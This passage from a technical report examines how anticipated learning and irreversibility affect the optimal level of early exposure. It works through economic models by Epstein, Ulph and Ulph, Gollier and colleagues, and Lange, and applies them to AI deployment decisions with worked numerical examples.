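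The quality of the information can also change the answer. As a function of h, J_x is flat at zero up to one third, falls to −5 at one half, and stays there. Because it bends down and then up, Epstein's general test does not determine the sign of the effect. With an 80% accurate test and a prior of 0.3, the system fails 38% of the time, and the developer withdraws it after every fail. The threshold is 0.38 × 5 = 1.9, above the 1.5 for perfect information, because false alarms also lead to withdrawals. At a prior of 0.4, perfect information leaves the threshold at 2, but the 80% test raises it to 2.2.

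### When waiting is costly too

A developer who can withdraw only at a cost may also lose something by starting late. Let c be the extra cost of deploying a unit in the second period instead of the first. The marginal value of exposure is then

J_x = 10 − 30h, but never below −k or above c

If the evidence is good enough, a developer who waited will deploy and pay c, so early deployment saves that cost. If the evidence is bad enough, a developer who deployed will withdraw and pay k. In between, neither developer changes anything, and their payoffs differ by the average payoff from running a unit.

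The option to start late puts an upper limit on J_x, which favours caution, while the option to withdraw puts a lower limit on it, which favours exposure. With a withdrawal cost of 5, a prior of 0.3 and a late-start cost c between 1 and 10, the average J_x is 1 without learning and 0.7c − 1.5 with perfect learning. Learning therefore favours early deployment if c is above about 3.6 and caution if it is below.

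Kolstad found a similar ambiguity for greenhouse gases. Pindyck summarises an earlier Kolstad model in which the pollutant never decays. In that model, faster learning lowers first-period emissions if pollution control has no sunk cost, but the effect is ambiguous if the cost is at least partly sunk. Pommeret and Prieur (2009) explain in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that the net effect in Kolstad's 1996 theory depends partly on how fast the gas decays and how fast the control equipment wears out. The 1996 model assumes that emissions cannot fall below zero, since nobody can take back past pollution. This limit had no effect in Kolstad's simulations because the planner never wanted to go below zero. Uncertainty and irreversibility together then favoured less pollution control.

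That result depends on Kolstad's assumption that sunk equipment caps later emissions. Pommeret and Prieur object that a company with cleaner equipment can still emit more by producing more. They assume instead that companies cannot undo their investment in the equipment, and their calibrated model gives the opposite result, with lower pollution than if everything were reversible. But if pollution control is cheap enough, pollution in their model is higher than in the reversible case.

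Other models with both kinds of irreversibility are weaker evidence about anticipated learning. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, find that the irreversible build-up of gas affects emissions more than sunk equipment does, but nobody in their model can act on new information. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find no simple effect when the amount of pollution is only slightly unpredictable, and a case for immediate cuts when it is unpredictable enough. However, they vary how much the pollution fluctuates, which changes both the risk and what a planner can learn by waiting.

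Pindyck's model has the same limitation. If the discount rate is 4% and the damage per unit of pollution has no trend but fluctuates by 20% a year, his formula doubles the damage needed to justify a policy with sunk costs. Pommeret and Prieur add that the irreversibility of pollution creates no option value in Pindyck's analysis, so the model includes the reason to delay precaution but not the opposing reason to avoid permanent damage.

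## Check whether today's exposure adds to later damage

The farmland planner's highways matter in the second period only because they limit how the planner can use the land. Pollution also affects later welfare directly, because first-period exposure adds to a stock. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today is still in the air later, and it makes the next tonne more harmful.

Economists call payoffs separable if first-period exposure does not directly add to later damage, and nonseparable if it does. Arrow, Fisher and Henry worked with separable payoffs. Other economists nevertheless applied their conclusion to global warming, and argued that governments should cut emissions more today because they expect to know more later. Ulph and Ulph showed that this does not follow in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997). Even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's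 conditions, because J_x is neither convex nor concave in beliefs. In their numerical climate model, expecting to learn more lowered the optimal level of abatement now at most parameter values.

### A small model of emissions

*Option Value and Flexibility* describes Ulph and Ulph's model, in which emissions bring a benefit in each period and the damage is a function of total emissions, multiplied by an unknown severity.

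Suppose a planner emits x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second. Emitting x in a period brings a benefit of x − x²/2. The stock S = x₁ + x₂ causes damage of zS²/2, where z is the severity. Before the signal, z has a 3/4 chance of being 0 and a 1/4 chance of being 8, so its mean is 2. Let m be the mean of z after the signal.

In the second period, one more unit of emissions brings a benefit of 1 − x₂ and causes damage of mS. The planner sets these equal, which gives

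x₂ = (1 − m·x₁)/(1 + m)

and a stock of S = (1 + x₁)/(1 + m). One more unit of x₁ also causes damage of mS, so

J_x = −(1 + x₁)m/(1 + m)

As m rises, this falls steeply at first and then levels off, so it is convex. By Epstein's test, better information raises first-period emissions or leaves them unchanged.

The harm from an extra unit is the severity times the stock, and an informed planner keeps the stock small when the severity is high. In the earlier emissions example, the unknown amount was added to the stock rather than multiplied by it, so learning had no effect.

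So far the planner can remove past emissions by choosing a negative x₂. Now suppose removal is impossible, so x₂ must be at least 0. If m is above 1/x₁, the planner would like to remove some of the stock but can only stop adding to it. The stock then stays at x₁, and J_x becomes −m·x₁. The graph of J_x against m bends upwards until m reaches 1/x₁, then bends sharply downwards and continues as a straight line that falls more steeply, so the model meets neither of Epstein's conditions.

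| | First-period emissions | Second period if z = 0 | Second period if z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Perfect learning, removal possible | 0.64 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Perfect learning, removal impossible | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is easy to check. If z is 0, first-period emissions do no harm. If z is 8, the planner emits nothing more, and an extra unit of x₁ adds 8x₁ of damage. The average added damage is 2x₁, which equals the unit's benefit of 1 − x₁ when x₁ is one third.

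Irreversibility lowers the informed planner's first-period emissions from 0.64, the level if removal were possible, to 0.33. But learning still raises them, from 0.20 to 0.33. Comparing 0.64 with 0.33 measures the effect of irreversibility, which a modeller could easily mistake for the effect of learning.

### The same payoffs can give the opposite sign

With a different prior, learning can also lower emissions in this model. Suppose z is 2 with probability 0.9 and 32 with probability 0.1, so its average is 5. A planner who will learn nothing emits 1/11, or about 0.091, in each period. With perfect learning and no removal, the planner emits 1/12, or about 0.083, in the first period. If removal were possible, learning would raise first-period emissions to about 0.18.

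In the first example, emissions were harmless after good news, so the planner could emit more later without making earlier emissions harmful. In the second, emissions do harm even after good news. The informed planner still emits about 0.28 in the second period after good news, and this larger stock makes each first-period unit more harmful. After bad news, the planner can cut emissions by only the small amount that an uninformed planner would have emitted.

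The choice of benefit and damage functions matters too. *Option Value and Flexibility* gives the rule for Ulph and Ulph's model when removal is possible. Write G for the second-period benefit and D for the damage before multiplying by severity, with primes for derivatives. Learning raises first-period emissions if

[2(−G″/G′) − G‴/(−G″)] + [2D″/D′ − D‴/D″]

is positive, and lowers them if it is negative. Quadratic functions have no third derivative, so the expression is positive. It is zero if G is log x₂ and D is −log(K − S), where K is a stock at which damage becomes infinite. Replacing both logarithms with square roots makes it negative. A modeller who chooses quadratic functions for convenience has therefore already chosen the sign, unless irreversibility changes it.

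The planner may also be able to reduce the harm from a given stock, which is known as adaptation. *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning* adds adaptation to a climate model and finds that it weakens the effect of the irreversibility constraint. In the first example above, suppose the planner can pay 0.2 in the second period to halve the severity. An uninformed planner would not pay, but an informed planner who cannot remove emissions would pay after bad news, and could therefore emit 0.50 in the first period instead of 0.33. If the planner can remove emissions, the best first-period choice stays at 0.64, because removal is a better response to bad news than adaptation. Adaptation therefore reduces the effect of irreversibility on first-period emissions from about 0.30 to 0.14.

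### Ulph and Ulph's own condition

Ulph and Ulph also derived a condition under which learning does favour lower emissions now. Economists usually report that learning cannot raise first-period emissions if the irreversibility constraint already binds for a planner who expects to learn nothing. The constraint binds when this planner would like to remove emissions in the second period.

The stock can never be smaller than x₁, so an extra unit of first-period emissions causes damage of at least m·x₁, and J_x never lies above the straight line −m·x₁. If the constraint binds without learning, the uninformed planner is on that line. Learning spreads the posteriors out, but the average of J_x over them still cannot be above the line, so learning lowers the marginal value of emissions or leaves it unchanged. The same argument works for any damage function that rises faster as the stock grows.

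The uninformed planner in this case already plans to emit nothing later. An informed planner cannot emit less than that after bad news but may emit more after good news, which makes their earlier emissions more harmful. Learning can therefore raise the harm from first-period emissions but cannot reduce it.

Suppose the first-period benefit is 2x₁ − x₁²/2, and z is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A planner who will learn nothing emits 0.67 in the first period and nothing in the second, when they would remove some of the stock if they could. A planner who will learn z emits 0.64 in the first period, then another 0.18 if z is 1 and nothing if z is 3.

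The condition is hard to meet. If benefits are the same in both periods and the planner gives them equal weight, as in the first two examples, a planner who will learn nothing emits the same positive amount in each period, so the constraint never binds. It can bind if the benefit of exposure is temporary, or if the planner gives later payoffs much less weight. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, since learning lowered emissions in the example with severities of 2 and 32, where the constraint did not bind without learning.

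A modeller can check it by solving the problem without learning. If the best plan is to stop completely in the second period and the planner would reverse some exposure if they could, learning favours caution or has no effect. Otherwise, the modeller has to calculate the average J_x for the signal they expect.

### Whether old exposure still brings benefits

A model of AI can differ from the emissions model even if danger accumulates in both. Past emissions do harm but bring no further benefit, whereas an AI system released last year may still be useful as well as dangerous.

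Suppose the second-period benefit comes from everything in use and is S − S²/2, and keep the damage at zS²/2 and the original prior. The second-period payoff now depends only on the total. The developer can add to the total but cannot reduce it below x₁, so

J_x = min(0, 1 − (1 + m)x₁)

This is concave. Learning lowers the best first-period exposure from 0.50 to 0.38, whereas in the emissions model learning raised it from 0.20 to 0.33. Danger accumulates the same way in both models, but here old and new exposure have the same later effects, so the payoffs are separable when written in terms of total exposure. *Option Value and Flexibility* makes the same change of variable for a firm that builds up capital, and finds that learning then affects the first investment only if the firm cannot reverse it.

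Published model weights could fit either version. The copies in circulation bring benefits as well as risks if people go on using the model, but they are closer to a stock of pollution if users soon move to a better model while criminals keep the old one. The effect also requires the harm from an extra copy to depend on how many are already in circulation. If each copy does the same expected harm regardless of the others, and old copies bring no later benefit, J_x is −m, which is linear, so learning has no effect on first-period exposure.

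Safety work also directly affects later welfare if it reduces the harm from future deployment. *Option Value and Flexibility* studies a model of this kind, in which an investment a reduces the expected loss per unit of capital, and the owner chooses the amount of capital b after receiving information about the risk.

Suppose a developer does an amount a of safety work now, spending a²/2 on it, and deploys an amount b later. Deployment brings a benefit of b − b²/2 and causes damage of (1 − a)zb, where z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A developer who will learn nothing chooses a = 1/3, because they will deploy without knowing whether the system is dangerous. A developer who will learn z before deploying chooses a = 0, because safety work has no value if the system is harmless, and if it is dangerous, they can avoid the damage by not deploying.

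Here learning favours less precaution now, even though nothing in the model is irreversible. This result depends on the developer being able to stop and on the safety work having nothing else to protect. It also depends on the benefit function. With a logarithmic benefit, learning has no effect on the investment, and with a square-root benefit, learning increases the investment.

### The reply of Narain, Hanemann and Fisher

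Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than these results suggest. They first dispute the conditions that other economists treated as necessary.

One of these comes from Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*. Their model is separable, so their warning is about unusual payoffs, not stocks. They prove that learning favours keeping more options open if the payoff is strictly quasi-concave, which for a single choice means it has at most one peak. They also give an example in which this condition fails and learning has the opposite effect.

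In that example, a planner keeps an amount x₁ of a resource and can later use any part of it. In one of two equally likely states, each unit used is worth 2. In the other, using x₂ units is worth 1 − cos x₂, which rises and falls between 0 and 2. The planner can keep up to about 7.85 units without loss, and each further unit kept lowers the total value by 1.25.

An informed planner in the second state stops at the top of the first wave and gains nothing by keeping more. An uninformed planner uses everything they have kept, because each unit may be worth 2. Keeping slightly more than 7.85 also takes them closer to the top of the second wave. The informed planner therefore keeps 7.85 units and the uninformed planner keeps about 8.90, so learning reduces how many options the planner keeps.

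Narain and colleagues change the payoff after the first wave and report that the irreversibility effect returns, although the payoff is still not strictly quasi-concave. This is true, for example, if the payoff stays at zero after the first wave. They conclude that Freixas and Laffont's condition, like Epstein's, is sufficient but not necessary, and they make the same objection to Gollier and colleagues' conditions. But this does not show that the effect usually holds.

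Narain and colleagues also argue that economists have defined the irreversibility effect too narrowly. Under the usual definition, a first choice is more flexible if it leaves a larger set of second choices. They instead identify the first-period choice that gives the most flexibility, and that choice may depend on the details of the model. Under their definition, the effect holds if better information moves the best first choice closer to the most flexible one, or no further away.

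Narain and colleagues apply this definition to Epstein's example of a firm that orders capital first and hires labour later. Learning makes the firm order less capital if labour can easily replace capital, and more if it cannot. Epstein took this as evidence that the effect of learning is ambiguous. They reply that learning moves the firm towards flexibility in both cases, where flexibility is the range of output the firm can produce by varying its labour. Less capital widens that range when labour is a good substitute, and more capital widens it when labour is a poor one.

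The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour replaces capital, and the dividing line is an elasticity of 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the returns to scale. If doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 1.41, μ is 0.5 and the line is at 2. The same line determines whether learning raises or lowers the order, so the new definition explains Epstein's result without changing it. Narain and colleagues concede that if the firm must use capital and labour in fixed proportions, it is hard to tell which amount of capital is more flexible.

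The wider definition does not settle the emissions example either. When removal is impossible, lower first-period emissions leave a larger set of final stocks reachable, so zero emissions seems the most flexible choice. But learning raises emissions from 0.20 to 0.33, so the irreversibility effect fails.

But flexibility could also mean the range of results, as it does for the firm. If second-period emissions can be anything from 0 to 1, damage can vary by 4 + 8x₁ when z is 8. By this measure, higher first-period emissions give more flexibility, and the irreversibility effect holds. The planner should emit 0.33 under either definition, so the choice of definition affects only whether we say the irreversibility effect holds.

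In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher add that the effect holds if information is worth more to someone with greater flexibility. This is close to Epstein's test, since a convex J_x means information is worth more at higher exposure. In the emissions example without removal, perfect information is worth 0.315 to a planner who has emitted 0.20 and 0.356 to one who has emitted 0.33. A modeller can compare these values without deciding which planner is more flexible.

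### When people are unwilling to shift consumption over time

Narain and colleagues accept that the irreversibility effect fails in another of Epstein's examples. A person divides their wealth among consumption in three periods. First-period savings earn a known return, and second-period savings earn an unknown one. The person receives information about the unknown return before deciding how much to save in the second period. Saving more in the first period leaves more choices later, so if the effect held, expecting to learn would raise first-period saving.

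Epstein identifies two opposing effects of expected information on saving. It gives people a reason to save more, so that they have more wealth to invest if the news is good. But it also makes any given amount of savings more valuable, so they can afford to consume more now. The net effect depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption between periods. Learning raises first-period saving if the elasticity is above 1, lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, and has no effect if it is 1.

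Suppose first-period savings keep their value, each unit saved in the second period becomes either 4 or 0.25 with equal probability, and consumption counts equally in all three periods. If the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 2, learning the return before choosing second-period saving raises first-period saving from 71.9% of wealth to 73.8%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same information lowers first-period saving from 71.1% to 70.3%.

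Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2007), in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, repeat that a low elasticity makes the effect fail. Their earlier paper calls this a special case, because a standard investment analysis simply adds up the benefits from all periods. That defence works for a company that cares only about its total expected profit, but less well for a government that cares about how well people live in each period, since an elasticity below 1 only means that people strongly prefer steady consumption.

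Narain and colleagues attribute the failure to this preference, not to risk aversion. In their simulations, which varied the two separately, learning lowered first-period saving only when the elasticity was below 1, whether risk aversion was high or low. In the usual expected-utility model, however, the elasticity is 1 divided by relative risk aversion, so a modeller who assumes strong risk aversion also assumes that people are unwilling to shift consumption over time.

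## Check the attitude to risk: prudence against risk aversion

Epstein's result for savers is also a result about attitudes to risk, because in that model relative risk aversion, written γ, is 1 divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Expecting to learn therefore raises saving if γ is below 1 and lowers it if γ is above 1. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra unit if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

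The reason for the change of sign is visible in the marginal value of first-period saving. Let z be the unknown return and M the average of z^(1−γ) under the beliefs held when choosing second-period saving. If consumption counts equally in all periods, an extra unit saved in the first period has a value proportional to

(1 + M^(1/γ))^γ

M is linear in beliefs, so all that matters is whether this expression is convex or concave in M. When γ is ½, it is √(1 + M²), which is convex, and when γ is 2, it is (1 + √M)², which is concave. When γ is 1, M always equals 1, so beliefs have no effect.

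In the earlier example with returns of 4 or 0.25, learning raises the average of the expression from 1.60 to 1.68 if γ is ½, and lowers it from 6.04 to 5.63 if γ is 2.

### A model in which the danger accumulates

Epstein's saver faces an uncertain return but no accumulating danger. Gollier and colleagues found the same dividing line in a model of a good that may turn out to be toxic. They had in mind cases such as asbestos, low-level radiation and greenhouse gases, where harm depends on total exposure over time.

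Society consumes c₁ of the good in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of the first-period amount is still harmful later, so the harmful stock is δc₁ + c₂. Each unit of this stock destroys x units of second-period consumption, and nobody knows x at the start. Society chooses c₁, receives a signal about x, and then chooses c₂. It maximises

u(c₁) + E[max E v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]

where u and v are the utilities of the two periods, the inner average uses the posterior beliefs and the outer one runs over the signals. In an application to AI, c would be the amount of deployment, δ the share of early deployment that goes on doing harm, and x the later income lost per unit.

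Damage here reduces consumption, whereas in Ulph and Ulph's model it was a separate loss of welfare. The same loss therefore hurts more when people have less, so attitudes to risk matter. A company that cares only about expected profit can skip this check, though not the earlier ones. If v is a straight line, the expected loss from an extra unit of early exposure is δ times the average of x. That average is linear in beliefs, so learning has no effect through this channel.

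Gollier and colleagues simplify the problem with a change of variable. Write C for the harmful stock and z for 1 − x, the net gain from a unit of it. Second-period consumption is then

zC − δc₁

This is what an investor would have after putting C into a risky asset with return z and paying a fixed bill of δc₁. The bill arises because each unit consumed early means consuming δ less later to keep the stock at C. The marginal value of exposure is therefore −δ times expected marginal utility in the second period. If anticipated learning raises that expected marginal utility, people should choose less exposure now.

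### Richer on average, but less predictable

Better information affects expected marginal utility in two opposite ways. One is what Gollier and colleagues call a wealth effect. People who will know more can choose the stock better, so they expect to consume more on average and, like Epstein's savers, can consume more now.

But acting on news also makes people's later consumption more variable, as seen from the first period. They will take a large stock after good news, and some of that news will be misleading. The precautionary effect is that this added variability gives many people a reason to hold something in reserve.

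The strength of the wealth effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The strength of the precautionary effect depends on absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which Miles Kimball introduced in 1990 to measure how strongly a future risk makes people save.

The two effects are easiest to compare when the risk is small. Let m be the average of z and s the average of z². The best stock is then about m/(As), which brings an average gain of m²/(As) and an average squared gain of m²/(A²s). The higher average lowers expected marginal utility by a fraction A times the first of these, or m²/s. The variability raises it by a fraction ½PA times the second, or (P/2A)·m²/s. Relative to a future without the gamble, expected marginal utility is

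1 + (P/2A − 1)·m²/s

The ratio m²/s is convex in beliefs, so better information raises its average. If P is greater than 2A, learning therefore raises expected marginal utility and lowers exposure now. If P is less than 2A, the wealth effect is stronger and learning raises exposure now.

When relative risk aversion is a constant γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption. P is then at least 2A exactly when γ is at most 1, the same threshold as in the savings model.

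### How far the condition reaches

Gollier and colleagues prove five propositions about when this comparison settles the sign. The first covers utility functions for which 1/A is a straight line in consumption, which economists call HARA functions (for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion). They have the form

v(w) = γ/(1−γ) · (η + w/γ)^(1−γ)

where w is consumption and η is a constant. For these functions, better information lowers first-period consumption if γ is between 0 and 1, and raises it if γ is above 1 or negative. In the logarithmic case, where γ is 1, it has no effect.

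The family contains most of the utility functions that modellers choose for convenience. Exponential utility is the limit as γ goes to infinity, where P equals A. Quadratic utility has γ = −1 and no prudence. In this model, picking either one amounts to assuming that learning favours more exposure, unless irreversibility outweighs this effect.

The second proposition shows that, for any utility function outside the HARA family, better information raises first-period consumption for some risks and lowers it for others. People's attitude to risk is therefore not enough to justify a precautionary rule outside that family, because the effect of better information also depends on the kind of risk they face.

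The third and fourth propositions restrict the risk instead of the utility function. The third covers small risks, and the fourth covers risks with only two possible levels of damage. In both cases, better information lowers first-period consumption if and only if P is at least 2A at every level of consumption. The fourth is the useful one for simple models of AI in which a system is either safe or harmful, because the modeller can use any utility function and only has to compare P with 2A.

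The fifth proposition adds irreversibility by requiring second-period consumption to be non-negative. Better information still lowers first-period consumption if P is at least 2A and at least one of three conditions holds: the utility function is HARA, the risk is small, or the risk has two levels. The proposition does not determine the direction of the effect when P is below 2A.

The condition demands more than economists' common assumption that people accept larger gambles as they grow richer, which requires only that P be at least A. Gollier and colleagues support the condition by citing an index of risk aversion, −v″/(v′)², that Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1982. This index falls as people grow richer exactly when P is greater than 2A, but that supports the condition only if one already thinks the index should fall with wealth. A 1996 result by Christopher Carroll and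 Miles Kimball is more useful for modellers, because it suggests that the condition still holds when a model includes further independent risks or more periods.

### A worked example

Gollier and colleagues illustrate the propositions with a numerical example that can be solved by hand. Utility in each period is (100 + consumption)^(1−γ)/(1−γ), δ is 0.9, and x is 1.15 or 0.8 with equal probability. A unit of the good is therefore worth having if damage is low but not if it is high. The signal moves the odds to either 70:30 or 30:70.

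Let W be 100 − 0.9c, where c is first-period consumption. In the second period, the planner has W to start with and chooses a stock with a return of −0.15 or 0.2. This is a portfolio problem, and a planner with twice the wealth will take twice the stock and end up with twice as much. The best attainable second-period value is therefore

J = g · W^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where g depends on beliefs but not on c, and the marginal value of exposure is

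J_c = −0.9 · g · W^(−γ)

Information can never lower an expected-utility maximiser's best payoff, so J is convex in beliefs. If γ is below 1, the divisor 1 − γ is positive, so g is also convex, which makes J_c concave. If γ is above 1, the divisor is negative, so g is concave and J_c is convex. If γ is 1, J is log W plus a term that depends only on beliefs, so beliefs have no effect on J_c. By Epstein's test, learning therefore lowers exposure when γ is below 1, raises it when γ is above 1 and leaves it unchanged when γ is 1.

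For a γ of ½, with p as the probability of low damage, g is the square root of 7p²/3 + 7(1−p)²/4. This is 1.010 at even odds, 1.141 after the good message and 1.033 after the bad one, so it averages 1.087 with learning. The best c satisfies

(100 − 0.9c)/(100 + c) = (0.9g)²

with the average of g on the right. The solution is 10.0 without learning and 2.3 with it. The same method gives the rest of the first two columns below. The last column adds the rule that the planner cannot remove what people have already consumed. After a bad message they then consume nothing more, and each early unit costs 0.72 or 1.035 units of later consumption.

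| γ | No learning | Learning, removal possible | Learning, removal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

One of these figures differs from the published text. Gollier and colleagues write that, when γ is ½, learning lowers consumption from 10 to 4 if removal is possible, but their equations give 2.3. The equations give 4.0 for slightly weaker messages, which move the odds to 67.5:32.5. Both the published text and this report give a starting value of 10 and a final value below 2 when removal is impossible.

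The first row shows both forces. Without learning, the planner ends the second period with either 0.75 or 1.33 times W, and 1.04 times W on average. With learning and removal possible, the average rises to 1.31 times W, but the outcome ranges from 0.21 to 2.05 times W. When γ is ½, the extra variability matters more than the higher average.

The middle column isolates the effect of attitudes to risk, but the last column is the better guide to a real decision because the middle one relies on choices no planner could make. In the middle column, a planner with a γ of ½ would respond to the bad message by choosing second-period consumption of about −267, which means removing over a hundred times as much of the good as people ever consumed.

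When γ is 2, learning alone would raise consumption from 2.9 to 4.0, but irreversibility cancels most of the increase. The net effect depends on the strength of the signal. As the signal becomes stronger, the best first-period consumption rises from 2.91 to 3.03, where the ban on removal starts to matter, then dips to 3.00 at odds of 60:40 and reaches 3.12 at 70:30. Gollier and colleagues use this rise and fall as a counterexample to show that learning has no single effect here.

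In the first column, where the planner expects to learn nothing, raising γ from ½ to 2 lowers exposure from 10.0 to 2.9. This effect is easy to confuse with the effect of learning. High risk aversion can be a strong reason for caution and also make the prospect of news a reason for more exposure. With learning and no removal, the planner with a γ of 2 chooses more exposure than the one with a γ of ½.

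Gollier and colleagues suggest that logarithmic utility may explain why learning had little or no effect in several climate models of the early 1990s. Many of these models used logarithmic utility and had no irreversibility constraint, but Gollier and colleagues did not test the explanation on any of them.

### What the estimates of γ imply

Estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100 when Gollier and colleagues wrote their paper. A value of about 30 seemed necessary to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets.

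The evidence has since become more orderly. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, all of which infer γ from how households' consumption responds to the returns they can earn, and separate risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption over time. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour results that are statistically significant or fit the theory, the paper puts the average γ at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

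In an earlier version of the study, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), the uncorrected averages are 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance, both about seven times the corrected averages. The same paper compares the estimates with 446 values that modellers assumed in 200 other studies. The most common assumed value was 10 and the median was 6, whereas the most common estimate was 1.

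If removal is possible, the sign changes at γ = 1, which is also the average estimate, so these estimates cannot settle the question. Irreversibility moves the threshold. In the example above, with 70:30 messages and no removal, learning lowers exposure if γ is below about 1.6 and raises it if γ is higher. The corrected estimate from economics is below that threshold, and the range from finance is above it. The customary value of 10 is well above it, so a modeller who uses that value will find that learning raises exposure, but the estimates give little support for a γ that high.

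These estimates also come from ordinary changes in household spending and asset prices. Applying them to a danger that could destroy much of world income assumes that people's relative risk aversion stays the same at very different levels of consumption. If the harm is extinction, γ matters for a different reason, because no one would be left to consume less.

### Separating risk from time

In all these models, γ also determines how unwilling people are to shift consumption over time. Separating this from risk aversion requires a second parameter, ρ, which equals 1 divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Economists call ρ resistance to intertemporal substitution.

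Elminejad and colleagues warn that an average γ of 1 does not justify assuming logarithmic utility, which also requires an elasticity of 1. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek put the elasticity at about one third, which makes ρ about 3.

A referee suggested to Epstein that the savings result might depend only on the elasticity. Epstein reported the conjecture but did not find it obvious. Later simulations by Narain and colleagues supported it.

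The conjecture is easy to confirm for the worked example if removal is possible. Suppose the planner judges the news and the damage together as one risk, and replaces it by its certainty equivalent, meaning the sure amount they would find just as good. Because everything scales with wealth, this amount is kW for some number k. Better information always raises k. If the planner compares the two periods using ρ, an extra unit of early exposure costs

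0.9 · k^(1−ρ) · W^(−ρ)

A higher k raises this cost and lowers exposure if ρ is below 1, and does the opposite if ρ is above 1. Risk aversion affects the size of k but not the sign of its effect. The sign depends on willingness to shift consumption, even though the condition looked like one on risk aversion.

The difference can reverse the conclusion even when removal is impossible. The table compares two planners who are equally averse to risk, with a γ of 1:

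| | No learning | Learning, removal possible | Learning, removal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 1 (logarithmic utility) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Elasticity ⅓ | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

With logarithmic utility, learning lowers exposure from 5.6 to 4.3. With the lower elasticity, it raises exposure from 2.2 to 4.0. The planner in the second row wants to keep consumption even across the two periods. Information makes the second period better, so they consume more now.

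Climate economists have found that the two parameters also affect the overall level of caution differently. Ha-Duong and Treich (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Intergenerational Equity and Climate Change*, show that higher risk aversion with lower resistance to substitution leads to stricter control of emissions. They argue that using a single parameter for both may therefore lead modelers to misinterpret how sensitive policy is to it. A related working paper, *Recursive Intergenerational Utility in Global Climate Risk Modeling*, finds that higher resistance to substitution works like a higher discount rate, as long as the risk is not too large. Both results concern how far to cut emissions, not the effect of expecting to learn.

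### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

Everything so far assumes that the decision-maker can assign a single probability to each possible level of danger. Researchers who disagree about advanced AI may be unable to do so. Economists call a situation ambiguous when several sets of probabilities fit the evidence, and they call people ambiguity-averse when they give extra weight to the unfavourable sets.

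Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, argue against Gollier and colleagues that the precautionary principle is about the lack of scientific knowledge today, and that the prospect of learning more later is not essential to it. In their account, a planner fails to be precautionary by considering only actions whose consequences have agreed probabilities. They prove that deciding this way is not optimal for a wide class of preferences. Their argument needs only one period, so it can support caution without implying anything about anticipated learning.

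Berger (2014) also studies ambiguity without intermediate news. In that model, people make an effort to prevent or reduce a loss one period before they find out whether it happens. If more effort does not make the odds more ambiguous, ambiguity aversion raises effort in the most common situations.

Adding learning causes a deeper difficulty, because information can then make a decision-maker worse off. Suppose an AI system will yield 10 if it is safe and −20 if it is harmful, and everyone agrees the probability of harm is 0.2. Releasing it is worth 4 on average. An auditor will give a verdict before release, but the auditor's accuracy is unknown and could be anything from always wrong to always right.

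After either a pass or a fail, the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1. A developer who judges each option by its lowest possible expected payoff will therefore shelve the system after either verdict and get a payoff of 0. Without the audit, they would have released it and expected 4. An expected-utility maximiser would ignore a useless verdict, but this developer knows they won't be able to ignore it.

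This overturns even the simple argument for waiting, because anticipated learning can make the developer take the irreversible step. Suppose the developer can release the system permanently before the audit, which lowers their payoff by 1. If no audit is coming, waiting is worth 4 and early release is worth 3, so they wait. If an audit is coming, waiting is worth 0, so they release early to avoid hearing the verdict.

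The effect can also go the other way. *Climate Change and the Irreversibility Effect* (Lange 2003) studies emissions of a pollutant that accumulates, chosen by a planner who uses a weighted average of expected utility and the worst case. Giving more weight to the worst case can raise first-period emissions. With quadratic utility, anticipated learning lowers first-period emissions if the planner gives little weight to expected utility. Lange shows that learning favours caution in this model if and only if the value of learning is negative.

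A modeller who uses a worst-case rule should therefore calculate the value of the expected information before asking how it affects exposure. If the value is negative, Epstein's test does not apply, because it assumes that better information never leaves anyone worse off. The modeller also has to decide whether the developer could commit to ignoring the news, since a developer who could commit to that would have no reason to rush.

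## Check where the information comes from: waiting or deployment

The earlier checks mostly assumed learning by waiting, where information arrives over time regardless of how much exposure the developer chooses. With learning by doing, information comes only from use, which gives the developer a reason for exposure that Epstein's test leaves out. Two economic models of AI adoption imply different speeds, largely because one assumes learning by waiting and the other learning by doing.

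### The value of the information that exposure produces

Let i be the amount of information that arrives before the second choice, and let V(x, i) be the expected second-period value, which is the average of J(x, q) over the posteriors. With learning by waiting, i does not depend on exposure, and the best exposure satisfies

B′(x) + V_x = 0

where V_x is the average marginal value of exposure from Epstein's test. With learning by doing, i rises with x, and the condition gains a term:

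B′(x) + V_x + V_i · i′(x) = 0

The new term is the value of the information that one more unit of exposure produces. V_i is never negative, except under the worst-case rules discussed earlier, and i′(x) is not negative as long as wider use reveals at least as much as narrower use. The term therefore favours more exposure than the developer would choose if equally good information arrived regardless of exposure.

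Learning by doing does not necessarily raise exposure compared with no learning, because information also changes V_x. If exposure is irreversible, that change favours caution.

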